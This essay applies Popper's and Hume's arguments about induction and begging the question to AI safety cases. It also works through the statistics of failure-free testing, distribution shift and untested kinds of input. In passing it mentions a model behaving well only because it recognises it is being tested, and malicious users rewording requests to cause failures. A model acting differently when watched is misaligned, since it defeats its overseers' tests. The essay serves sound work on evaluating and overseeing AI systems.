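# Popper's charge of begging the question, applied to AI safety cases that rely on generalisation to deployment

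## What a safety case infers, and what it is to beg the question

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true, and philosophers have long argued about what, if anything, justifies relying on it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) answered that nothing does. A general principle that justified such inferences would either come from experience or hold independently of it. If it came from experience, it would need a further principle to justify it, and so on without end. Immanuel Kant tried to prove a principle that holds independently of experience, but Popper thought the proof begged the question.

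The dispute arises in practice in AI safety. Companies that build AI models watch how a model behaves in training and in tests, and infer by induction how it will behave once people are using it. The written argument for such a conclusion needs a premise that connects the model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour in use. A critic can raise Popper's charge by asking whether the support for that premise already assumes it.

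### Hume's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* takes the usual example, bread, from David Hume. People expect a loaf to nourish them because similar-looking loaves always have. Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. He thought it would have to rely on a principle that unobserved instances resemble observed ones, which commentators now call the Uniformity Principle. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind found in mathematics, can't establish this principle, because it establishes only what nobody can conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive of a loaf that looks like the others but poisons the person who eats it. Reasoning from experience, which Hume called probable, already relies on the future resembling the past, so using it to establish the principle would be, in his words, "taking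 that for granted, which is the very point in question". Since Hume recognised no other kind of reasoning, he concluded that no argument supports the principle. He did not advise anyone to stop expecting bread to nourish, and he attributed the expectation to custom, a natural instinct that he suspected was more dependable than reason.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its top-level claim might be that a reactor will not release more than a certain dose of radiation. The evidence might include test results, calculations and inspection records, and the argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. The setting is part of the claim, so a good case for running a system in one place may be worth little in another.

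*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice of writing safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In 1992, regulations made safety cases compulsory for Britain's offshore installations. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to the arguments and evidence that support them. Railways, car makers and hospitals also write safety cases.

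AI developers began to take the idea seriously in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research programme that year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to argue that a model will not cause serious harm because it cannot. They expected this argument to stop working as models improved, after which developers would have to show that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so. Both arguments generalise from tests, since a capability that testers failed to find may appear later. Once a model has the capability, though, the safety case depends on how the model will act in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

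In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the practice to training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. According to a Chinese press report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a colleague to write a dissenting report looking for holes in each safety case, and the training team must answer it. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run.

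Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is scrapped. AI developers mostly start theirs once the model exists, and treat the model as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

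That is a fair complaint about how much a safety case relies on tests, but it does not remove the need for induction. A developer who points to careful choices in training must still infer that those choices will shape the model's behaviour in deployment.

### The generalisation premise

Stripped down, the typical AI safety case has three steps:

(1) In training and testing, the model behaved acceptably.

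(2) If it behaved acceptably there, it will behave acceptably in deployment.

(3) So it will behave acceptably in deployment.

Step 1 summarises the record, which is everything anyone observed of the model's behaviour before the deployment in question. Step 2 is the generalisation premise. It seldom appears in a safety case as a single line like this. It tends to be scattered among remarks about how realistic the tests were, and sometimes it is missing.

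Without it, step 3 does not follow. Suppose that testers put ten thousand questions about chemistry to a model, all in English, and that it refused every request whose answer would help someone make a poison. Once the public has access, some people write in Welsh, some spread a request over forty messages, and one company connects the model to a laboratory's ordering system. The model could help any of these people make a poison despite its perfect test score. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the inputs a model gets in training or testing and those it gets in use. The model might also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. In either case, step 1 can be true and step 3 false. Even if the new questions were exactly like the old ones, a statement about the old ones would not settle how the model answers the new ones.

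Adding step 2 makes the argument deductively valid, so anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. The philosopher P. F. Strawson considered in 1952 whether some supreme premise could turn inductions into deductions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives his objection that unless the added premise is a necessary truth, it needs justifying too, and the original problem returns. All the uncertainty about whether test results carry over to use is now in step 2, where a reader can see it and ask what supports it.

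Hedging a premise makes it easier to support, but the structure of the argument stays the same, and the weaker premise still needs support. Safety engineers accept that some risk always remains, and British regulation requires only that risk be as low as reasonably practicable. A careful developer will therefore write that the model will *very probably* behave acceptably, or that it will do so in all but a stated fraction of conversations.

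The generalisation premise is far narrower than Hume's Uniformity Principle. Hume's principle is notoriously vague, since the future resembles the past in some respects and differs in others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a person has been under 40 on every birthday so far is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next. Philosophers including Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have concluded that no single principle lies behind all inductive inferences, and that each depends on some more specific factual assumption. The generalisation premise fits that description well, because it concerns one model, one body of tests and one deployment, and only those respects in which behaviour counts as acceptable.

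So someone can doubt the generalisation premise without being a sceptic. A person who trusts induction about bread, bridges and most software may still think that a particular set of tests is a poor guide to a particular deployment. Ordinary evidence could change their mind, whereas on Hume's argument no evidence could establish the Uniformity Principle for someone who did not already rely on it.

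### Two kinds of circular argument

To beg the question, or commit *petitio principii*, is to support a claim with a reason that only someone who already accepts the claim could accept. Lander University's *Petitio Principii*, a teaching page on logic, gives an example. A boy shares two candy bars with his two younger brothers, giving them half a bar each and keeping a whole one. He says he gets more because he is the smartest. When one of the brothers later asks why he is the smartest, he answers that he has more candy.

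The argument is valid, since any statement follows from itself, but it gives a brother who doubted the claim no reason to stop doubting it. The same page quotes the philosopher David Sanford, who holds that the main purpose of an argument is to raise the confidence one can reasonably have in its conclusion, and that a question-begging argument always fails to do this.

In 1953, Richard Braithwaite distinguished two ways an argument can be circular. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion, openly or in disguise, among its premises. The boy's argument does this when his two answers are taken together. A safety case would do it too if its writers said, before release, that their tests were representative of deployment, and gave as their reason that the model would behave in deployment as it had in the tests.

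A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. The classic example is the argument that most inductive inferences have succeeded so far, so most inductive inferences succeed. Its premise is only about the past and does not contain the conclusion, but the step from premise to conclusion is itself an induction. Similarly, suppose a company uses an automated grader to score its models' answers, and checks the grader by having it grade its own grading. The company is following the rule "believe the grader's verdicts". No single verdict states that the grader is reliable, but the company has to follow the rule to reach that conclusion.

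Nobody defends premise-circular arguments as proofs, but some people defend rule-circular ones, mainly because there may be no better way to justify the most basic methods of reasoning. Any argument for modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", will use modus ponens somewhere, and an experimenter who tests human memory has to remember the results. Critics reply that such an argument cannot persuade anyone who is not already prepared to use the rule. David Papineau, who defends rule-circular arguments, grants this and says that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". In his view, it checks whether beliefs that people already hold are consistent. Even if this defence works for induction as a whole, it does little to justify relying on the grader, because an automated grader is not a basic faculty of the mind and the company could pay people to mark a sample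 by hand.

### Circular argument as an engineering fault

Safety engineers already recognise circular argument as a fault. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies for safety-case reviewers who have no training in logic. The first two are forms of circular reasoning. A circular argument restates its claim as a premise. A circular definition defines a key term so that the claim is trivially true, as would happen if a developer defined "acceptable behaviour" as whatever passes the developer's own tests.

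Before compiling the list, two of the researchers read three real safety cases and noted all the reasoning they thought was faulty. They agreed on 29 faults in a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. None of the 45 was a circular argument. The most common fault was giving reasons that did not bear on the claim, and four were hasty inductive generalisations. With only three documents and two readers, who often flagged different passages, this is little evidence of how common circular safety arguments are. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a weak safety case is circular.

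Other entries in the taxonomy describe faults that are more likely in a generalisation premise, such as an unrepresentative sample or an argument from ignorance. An argument from ignorance supports a claim by citing the lack of evidence against it. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception when a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence has found none. By that standard, AI developers accused of calling a model safe because they found nothing wrong commit this fallacy only if they didn't search hard or well enough.

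### Three verdicts on a generalisation premise

A generalisation premise may be an open assumption, stated as unproved, with the conclusion expressly conditional on it. The Swiss waste case comes close to this. It concerns safety over at least the next ten million years, and it assumes that anyone who disturbs the site will have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues point out that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis moot, though they find it hard to imagine how anyone could avoid the assumption. Readers may well think the assumption is a bad one, but they can see exactly what it is.

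The premise may instead have independent support, meaning grounds that someone who doubts how the model will behave in deployment could accept without giving up that doubt. Such support can be very weak and still be independent. Suppose a developer shows that its last six models behaved in public use much as they had in testing. Someone who rejects all induction will call this circular, but it is evidence for someone who accepts induction in general and distrusts only these tests. The argument can then turn to how similar the new model is to those six.

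The remaining possibility is that the premise begs the question, because only someone who already accepts the premise can use the support offered for it.

A premise can be unproved without being circular. The two are easy to confuse, partly because premise-circularity is hard to define. In *Is Validity Circular?*, Fulmer (2024) examines an old worry, going back at least to John Stuart Mill, that all valid arguments are circular by the definition of validity, and finds a real puzzle in it. By that standard, the three-step argument would be circular simply because its first two steps guarantee its third, and so would every mathematical proof. The useful charge is more limited, and concerns what someone offers in support of step 2. If they offer nothing, Greenwell and colleagues would classify the fault separately, as an unsupported assertion.

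The Lander page recommends exposing a question-begging argument by asking for evidence that its premises are true. A developer who replies that there is none yet, and that the conclusion holds only if the premise does, is openly making an assumption. But if the developer can only answer with the conclusion itself, that the model will behave well in deployment, they have begged the question.

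## Popper's argument against principles of induction

A critic who asks a developer for evidence, and then for evidence that the evidence is any good, is raising in one case the challenge that Popper raised against inductive inference as a whole. His argument takes up only a few pages of *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

The opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, begins with the common view that empirical science works by induction, meaning that scientists infer universal statements, such as theories, from singular ones, such as reports of observations. Popper points out that however many white swans people have seen, it may still be false that all swans are white. Some people would reply that they know from experience that such universal statements are true. But a report of an experience is only a singular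 statement, so they must mean that the truth of a universal statement somehow reduces to the truth of many singular ones, which is the inference they were supposed to justify.

Popper says that justifying inductive inferences would require a principle of induction, a statement that puts them into a logically acceptable form. Step 2 plays the same role in a safety case. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, thought that without such a principle scientists could not distinguish their theories from a poet's inventions. He added that all scientists accept the principle and that nobody seriously doubts it in everyday life. Popper replied that scientists might all be wrong, and asked what could justify the principle itself.

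### Logic, experience and the regress

An analytic statement, such as "No bachelor is married", is true because of logic or the meanings of its words, so denying it leads to a contradiction. A synthetic statement, such as "No bachelor in this street owns a dog", can be denied without contradiction. Popper argues that a principle of induction has to be synthetic. If it were a purely logical truth, he says, there would be no problem of induction, because inductive inferences would only draw out what their premises already contain, as deductions do.

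This brief version of the argument leaves out a point of logic, so Popper can seem to assume that there is a problem in order to prove it. Adding a logical truth to the premises of an invalid argument never makes it valid. So if a logical truth could take anyone from "every swan seen so far was white" to "all swans are white", the observations would entail the law by themselves. They don't, because an unseen swan could be black even if every swan seen so far was white.

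Trying to justify a principle of induction from experience leads to an infinite regress. The principle is a universal statement, since it covers inferences that nobody has made yet. Someone who claims to have learned it from experience has seen many inductive inferences succeed and concluded that such inferences succeed in general. That conclusion is another induction, so justifying it would take a higher-order principle, which would need to be justified in the same way.

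Popper had worked this out at greater length in his first book, *The Two Fundamental Problems of the Theory of Knowledge*, which he wrote between 1930 and 1933 and did not publish until 1979. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, quotes the hierarchy that Popper describes there:

- A natural law is a statement about singular empirical statements.
- A first-order principle of induction is a statement about natural laws. Anyone who infers a natural law by induction needs one.
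- A second-order principle of induction is a statement about first-order principles. Anyone who infers a first-order principle by induction needs one.
- The levels continue in the same way, each principle belonging to a higher type than the statements it is about.

Suppose ornithologists infer from ten thousand sightings that all swans are white. They are relying on a principle something like "a pattern that holds without exception in a large and varied sample holds everywhere". If someone asks why they believe this principle, they can list other patterns in zoology that held in samples and went on holding. But to infer the principle from that list, they must also claim that a method which has worked for the laws checked so far will work for the rest. They could look for evidence of that too, perhaps in the history of other scientific methods, but they would then need another claim to connect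 that history to the future.

Popper avoided the usual circular form of Hume's objection because, as Norton explains, he worried that opponents could dismiss it as meaningless. Sentences that refer to themselves can produce paradoxes, such as "this sentence is false", and in 1908 Bertrand Russell had proposed sorting statements into types so that none could refer to itself. Under such a rule, a principle of induction that justifies itself is not a proper statement, but a defender of induction could say the same of the complaint about it. Popper put each principle in a higher type than the statements it covers, which removed the self-reference and still let him show that the justification never ends. Reichenbach had come close to this version around 1930, when he wrote that any justification of induction from experience presupposes the same law at a higher level.

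Popper's argument against justifying induction from experience relies on a regress rather than a circle. Someone who moves up his hierarchy offers new evidence at every level and never uses the conclusion as a premise. Wherever they stop, one statement is left as an open assumption, without support. Popper can therefore object that nobody can complete the justification, without accusing anyone of begging the question.

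Russell did make that accusation, against people who appeal to experience, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In a passage that Norton quotes, he writes that "we can never use experience to prove the inductive principle without begging the question". Experience might confirm the principle for cases that people have already examined, but only the principle itself could extend that confirmation to unexamined cases. Russell concludes that people must either accept the principle on its "intrinsic evidence" or give up any justification for their expectations about the future. Popper, by contrast, used the phrase "question-begging" about Kant, who thought that experience could not prove the principle.

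### Why "probable" does not help

Many defenders of induction claim only that its conclusions are probable. Reichenbach held that science never reaches truth or falsity, only degrees of probability in between. Popper thought this weaker claim faced the same problem. To assign a probability to a theory based on observations, a scientist needs a modified principle of induction, such as "nine in ten of the patterns that hold in a sample like this hold everywhere". This principle is also synthetic and universal, so it needs justification too. Calling the principle itself probable does not help, because that probability would also need a basis. In Popper's view, a logic of probable inference leads either to an infinite regress or to apriorism, his name for the doctrine that people can know a principle of induction independently of experience.

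Bayes's theorem gives the exact amount by which evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, but it starts from a prior probability that the mathematics does not supply. Choosing that prior means making an assumption about the world, and Popper's question applies to that assumption.

### Kant's transcendental deduction

Popper discusses apriorism only briefly in the *Logic*. He writes that Kant tried to escape the regress by taking the principle of induction, in the form of a "principle of universal causation", to be valid a priori, meaning independently of experience. Popper calls the attempt ingenious but says he does not think it succeeded. He gives no reason and does not mention begging the question.

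Some of this brevity is due to a page limit. Corvi's *An Introduction to the Thought of Karl Popper* (1997) reports that the publisher made Popper shorten his manuscript to no more than 240 pages, and that most of his detailed criticism of earlier philosophers was cut. The criticism of Kant is in the longer, earlier book, and readers need to know what Kant was trying to do to follow it.

Kant agreed with Hume that experience cannot show that every event must have a cause, since it shows only what happens, not what must happen. He also thought that the statement was synthetic, because an uncaused event involves no contradiction. If people know it, they know something synthetic and a priori, which means that it is about the world but they did not learn it from experience. The "transcendental deduction" in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787) is his attempt to show that people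 are entitled to use such principles. He took the word "deduction" from lawyers, who used it for an argument that someone has a legal right to something. "Transcendental" means that the argument is about what makes experience possible.

The argument starts from the fact that people experience objects and events, not just a stream of sensations. Kant's best-known illustration comes from a later chapter of the book, where he argues for causation in particular. Someone looking at a house may see the roof or the door first, and knows that the house has not changed. Someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down, and cannot reverse the order. The sensations come one after another in both cases. Kant argues that the observer can take the ship's movement as a real event only by supposing that a rule fixes the order, so that the later state follows from something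 earlier. More generally, he held that nobody could experience objects at all without a few basic concepts, including cause and substance, so anything people can experience must conform to those concepts.

Kant argued that nature conforms to what human thought requires because the understanding prescribes these laws to nature rather than drawing them from it. In his account, what people know as nature is the world as their minds have already ordered it, and they know nothing of things as they are in themselves. He called this view transcendental idealism.

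### What Popper said against it

Paitlová (2020), in *Kantovské nuance Popperovy rané teorie poznání*, sets out in detail Popper's early criticism of Kant's transcendental deduction. Popper took the deduction to be an attempt to prove that there are laws of nature, a statement of the same type as the principle of induction. He admired much of it, and thought Kant had discovered that all knowledge of reality depends on there being laws. But he held that its main result was only what he called an analytic thesis, which defines knowledge in natural science by stating that empirical science is impossible without laws. He regarded Kant's move from this thesis to a synthetic conclusion about the world as a misunderstanding.

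It helps to write out the argument that someone would need in order to get from the analytic thesis to the existence of laws:

(1) Empirical knowledge is impossible without laws of nature.

(2) People have empirical knowledge.

(3) So there are laws of nature.

The argument is valid and Popper accepts (1), so whether it succeeds depends on (2). Someone who doubts that past regularities will continue can admit that experience has been orderly so far. But (1) is true by definition only if "empirical knowledge" includes knowledge of laws that cover unobserved cases, and the doubter is asking whether anyone has such knowledge. A person can accept (2) only after setting that doubt aside, so offering (2) as a reason to set it aside begs the question.

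According to Paitlová, Popper finds the circularity in a slightly different place, in the argument that nature must obey laws because human reason prescribes laws to it. Kant's argument that reason prescribes laws depends on the results of the deduction, so the explanation doesn't help anyone who doubts those results.

Popper also accused Kant of confusing psychology with the theory of knowledge. Transcendental idealism might explain why people *expect* regularities before they have any experience, but the expectation could still be wrong. Popper thought that people do have such expectations, and that they are inborn through biological adaptation. He was willing to call them synthetic a priori judgements, but added that they often turn out to be false. In a passage that Soboleva quotes, he praises Kant for understanding that people must approach nature with hypotheses and question it. He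 objected to the idea that these hypotheses are guaranteed to be true. In a later book, *Conjectures and Refutations*, he argued that if the human intellect really imposed its laws on nature, it would have to succeed every time. It would then be hard to see why a priori knowledge such as Newton's was so difficult to come by, he wrote in a passage quoted on the blog page *Karl Popper on Kant and a priori ideas* (Matt, 2010).

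The phrase "question-begging" comes from Popper's autobiography, *Unended Quest*. The Proceedings of the Friesian School's *Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)* quotes the passage, in which Popper recalls discussions with his friend Julius Kraft. One of their main subjects was the transcendental deduction, "which I regarded as question-begging", and he says they argued about this and related subjects from 1926 to 1956. He makes the remark in brackets and gives no argument for it. His reasons are in the book he wrote in the early 1930s.

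### Nelson and Russell

Kraft had been a pupil of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson (1882–1927), who also thought that Kant's deduction begged the question. The Proceedings of the Friesian School presents his objection as a dilemma about the knowledge the deduction claims to provide. If that knowledge is synthetic and a priori, Kant is using the kind of knowledge whose existence he set out to prove. If it comes from experience, contingent facts are supposed to justify necessary principles. Popper's choice between apriorism and a regress has a similar structure, but it concerns the principle of induction rather than Kant's proof.

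Nelson drew a different conclusion. He followed Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843), who held that nobody can prove the most basic principles, because there is nothing more basic to prove them from. As Milkov (2012) explains in *Karl Popper's Debt to Leonard Nelson*, Fries and Nelson thought that philosophers could only uncover these principles by reflecting on knowledge that people already have. Popper objected that this replaces a question about what is true with a fact about what people think. Milkov thinks Popper misread them by taking their "immediate knowledge" to mean perception, when it also included the axioms of science. Even on Milkov's reading, Fries and Nelson openly ask people to trust certain principles without proof, which Popper can call dogmatic but not circular.

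Russell ended up defending a principle of this kind. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he drafted in the 1950s as a sequel to the *Logic*, Popper (1996) remembers hearing Russell speak in London soon after Popper arrived there in the autumn of 1935. Russell suggested that people have to assume some principle of induction that does not itself rest on induction, and that this marks the limit of empiricism. When Popper said in the discussion that he did not believe in induction at all, the audience thought he was joking, and laughed and clapped.

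In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell went further and proposed five postulates behind scientific inference, one of them meant to rule out action at a distance. Norton objects that these postulates suited a particular stage of physics, and that quantum mechanics has since made this one look quaint. Any attempt to solve Hume's problem by adopting a postulate runs a similar risk, because a postulate needs substantial content about the world to license more than a very few inferences, and that content may turn out to be false.

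### Objections to Popper

Popper was not sure that he had Kant right. He says that Russell's position was almost the same as the one he had, "rightly or wrongly", ascribed to Kant in the *Logic*. R. Hahn, in a 1982 German book that Paitlová discusses, argues that Popper misread Kant by confusing his "pure natural science", a small set of principles that hold of anything people can experience, with Newton's empirical physics. Kant held only those principles to be a priori. He says in the *Critique* that nobody can fully derive particular laws from the basic concepts, and that people need experience to learn of such laws at all. Hahn concludes that Kant regarded empirical laws as hypotheses, much as Popper did, and gave no guarantee that science would succeed.

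If Hahn is right, Popper's remark about Newton fails. The objection about the analytic thesis still holds, because it applies even to the modest claim that there are laws of some kind. Hahn's correction also makes Kant less useful to anyone who wants to justify particular inductions. Even if Kant had proved that every event has a cause, the proof would give no reason to expect the next swan to be white, because black swans have causes too. A principle of universal causation is therefore too weak to serve as a principle of induction, and Popper was probably wrong to equate the two.

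Drieschner (2005), in *Popper and Synthetic judgements A Priori*, complains more generally that Popper confuses two doubts. One is Hume's doubt about induction as such. The other assumes that there are laws of nature and asks whether the laws scientists currently accept are the right ones. Popper's own writing gives this complaint some support. Corvi quotes him as saying that scientific method presupposes the uniformity of nature, and she points out that nobody can prove this uniformity from experience. Testing can show that a supposed law is false, but it can't show that the laws which have held until now will still hold tomorrow. In Popper's own solution, theories are never probable and only gain "corroboration" by surviving severe tests. Drieschner agrees with earlier critics, including Wesley Salmon, that this does not straightforwardly solve Hume's problem, but he thinks it makes sense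 if read as close to Kant's solution.

"Nature has lasting laws" is a synthetic universal statement, and so is any rule for picking out which observed patterns are laws. Anyone who claims to know either from experience faces the regress, so Popper's attack on induction does not depend on confusing the two. Drieschner's distinction is a bigger problem for what Popper put in place of induction.

The regress is open to another objection. Popper assumes that an inference needs a general statement to justify it, but that demand would also cause trouble for deduction. Lewis Carroll made the point in 1895 with a tortoise who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but refuses to conclude "q" until Achilles adds a premise allowing the step, then another allowing that one, and so on. Popper could answer that a valid deduction never leads from truth to falsehood, whereas an induction can. That is a real difference,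 but any proof of it will use deduction. So the regress shows that nobody can justify induction to a person who demands a justification for every principle they are asked to use, but not that induction is irrational. Norton credits Popper with facing Hume's problem more squarely than Russell or Reichenbach did, but denies that science relies on a universal principle of induction.

### The generalisation premise in place of the principle

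The same argument applies to the generalisation premise. Like the principle of induction, this premise is not a logical truth, so it needs support from experience or from something more general.

Suppose a developer's last six models behaved in public use much as they had in testing. To conclude that the seventh will too, the developer needs a higher-level premise that the link between behaviour in testing and behaviour in use will also hold for the next model. It might support this premise by showing that the link survived earlier changes in how it trained its models. The evidence gets scarcer at each level. There may be millions of conversations with each model, but only six models and perhaps two big changes in training. Although Popper's hierarchy has no top, a real developer will run out of data after two or three levels.

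A reviewer who trusts induction in general doesn't need an endless series of answers, because she can stop at the first level where the evidence satisfies her. But the developer can still argue in a circle about similarity. The six earlier models are relevant only if the seventh resembles them in whatever made their tests a good guide to their behaviour outside the tests. Suppose the developer says it must resemble them because it got the same scores on the same tests. The reviewer doubts whether the seventh model's scores are evidence of how it behaves outside the tests, so she could accept this answer only by giving up that doubt. The developer could avoid the circle by comparing how it trained the models, or by using logs from a small trial with real customers.

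Apriorism has no exact counterpart here, since nobody claims to know how a neural network will behave without any experience of neural networks. The nearest thing is general reasoning about learning, some of which is mathematical. For example, if the test questions are a large random sample of the questions that users will ask, the failure rate in testing will probably be close to the failure rate in use. We can know this without observing a model, but it has the limitation that Popper found in Kant's deduction, because it leaves open whether the test questions are such a sample. The questions in the English chemistry test no longer were once people began to write in Welsh.

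Another argument about learning is even closer to Kant's. It says that this model must generalise, because it has learned a great deal and a system that couldn't generalise couldn't have learned anything. The conclusion may well be true, but like universal causation it is too weak to support a safety case. One model might have learned to refuse any request for help with poisons, and another to refuse only when the request is in English and looks like an exam question. Both have generalised from their training. Drieschner's two doubts here become whether the model follows any stable rule, and whether it follows the rule that the developer has in mind. General facts about learning might settle whether there is a stable rule without identifying it. A bolder theory, which predicted the particular rule that a given kind of training produces, would help much more, but it would be a factual claim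 about neural networks. Its support would have to come from earlier models, and the next generation could refute it, as physics overtook Russell's postulate.

In one respect, the developer is in a much better position than someone defending induction. The generalisation premise is about one artefact, not all of nature, so a reviewer can doubt it and still believe that the hardware will run the program correctly, or that customers in March will ask much the same things as they did in February. Evidence that relies on such beliefs does not beg the question against the reviewer. There may be too little of this evidence, but whether there is enough is a factual question about the particular model.

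In another respect, the generalisation premise is in a worse position than the principle of induction. Reichenbach could say that nobody seriously doubts the principle of induction in everyday life, but many people doubt that a given set of tests is a good guide to a given model, and they can live normally with that doubt. Hume had to eat even though he found no argument for expecting bread to nourish him, whereas a company that finds no independent support for its generalisation premise can postpone the release.

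## Counting tests without a failure

The simplest evidence a company could offer before a release is that the model failed none of n test tasks. From this, the company concludes that the model will seldom fail in use. Statisticians can work out exactly how strong a conclusion such a record supports and on what assumptions, which makes the generalisation premise unusually easy to find.

### From no failures to a bound

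Let p be the probability that the model fails a single task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

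p ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand clean tests therefore give a bound of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 3,000 at this level of confidence. The company would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day.

"95% confidence" means that if p were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. People often misread it as a 95% probability that p is below the bound. Anyone who wants a probability for p itself has to start with one from before the tests.

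### The same distribution

The calculation uses the same p for the tests and for later use. This is legitimate if the generalisation premise holds, meaning that both are random draws from one distribution, so each kind of task turns up as often in testing as in use.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, makes for failure-free testing. The first is that the test data follow the system's operational profile, which is the distribution of demands that users place on it during operation. The standard also assumes that the tests are independent, that the testers detect every failure, and that there are more than 100 tests and no failures.

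Most of the assumptions behind counting tests without a failure are realistic in a nuclear power station. At Sizewell B in England, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the software that shuts down the reactor, to support a claim that it fails no more than once in every thousand times it is needed. The software normally starts from the same state each time, and failures are easy to recognise because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

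Failures of a language model are harder to recognise. If an automated grader misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of some particular kind, the tests give no information about that kind. The tests are also unlikely to be independent when testers produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the testers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is about 3%.

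### Inputs of a kind nobody tested

Suppose that a share e of the inputs in deployment is of a kind that never appeared in the tests, such as the Welsh requests in the earlier example. The overall failure rate is then (1 − e)p + eq, where p is the failure rate on the kinds that testers covered and q is the rate on the new kind. The tests limit p to about 3/n. They put no limit on q, which could be as high as 1, so the bound becomes

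(1 − e)(3/n) + e

With 10,000 clean tests and e at 1%, this comes to about 1.03%, or 103,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. More tests of the same kinds shrink only the first term, so no number of them will bring the bound below 1%.

The formula is a special case of Bishop and Povyakalo's result for any mismatch between testing and use. They look for the failure rates, one for each kind of demand, that would cause the most failures in use without making a clean test record too improbable. In the worst case, the failures occur on the kind of demand that is most common in use relative to the number of tests it received. If a kind was never tested, the system could fail on it every time and still have a clean test record.

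In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If the mix of demands in use matches the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of demands in use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to about 4%. Running 300 more tests of that kind beforehand would have kept the bound to about 0.2%.

So the remedy is easy once somebody has thought of the kind of input that needs more tests. Nuclear engineers can list the emergencies their software has to handle, but nobody has a list of everything people might type into a chatbot. A developer who puts e at 1% is making a claim about users that a count of tests without a failure cannot support.

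Setting q at 1 may seem too pessimistic, because a model that refuses to help with poisons in English will probably refuse at least some of the time in Welsh. Anyone who thinks q is at most 10% can use that figure, which lowers the bound to about 0.13%. But they need grounds for the 10%, perhaps from experiments on how well a model's behaviour in one language carries over to another.

Malicious users are a further difficulty because they choose inputs they think are likely to cause a failure. Someone who finds a request that works will repeat it and may publish it. A type of request that made up a millionth of inputs in March could then make up a hundredth in April.

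### How much testing is enough

Engineers found the limits of counting failure-free tests long before anyone applied the method to language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of over a million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

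*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a simple rule for an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After it has run for t hours without failing, the observer should think it equally likely to fail within the next t hours or to last longer. To give the program even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini assumed for this calculation that the tests resemble real use.

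*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

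On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that a calculation based on only 100 cars was silly, since Tesla sells over a million a year. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before anyone allowed its cars onto the roads in large numbers. This is different from asking whether a large fleet has turned out to be safe. AI developers are in a similar position, since the hundreds of millions of conversations they would learn most from come after release.

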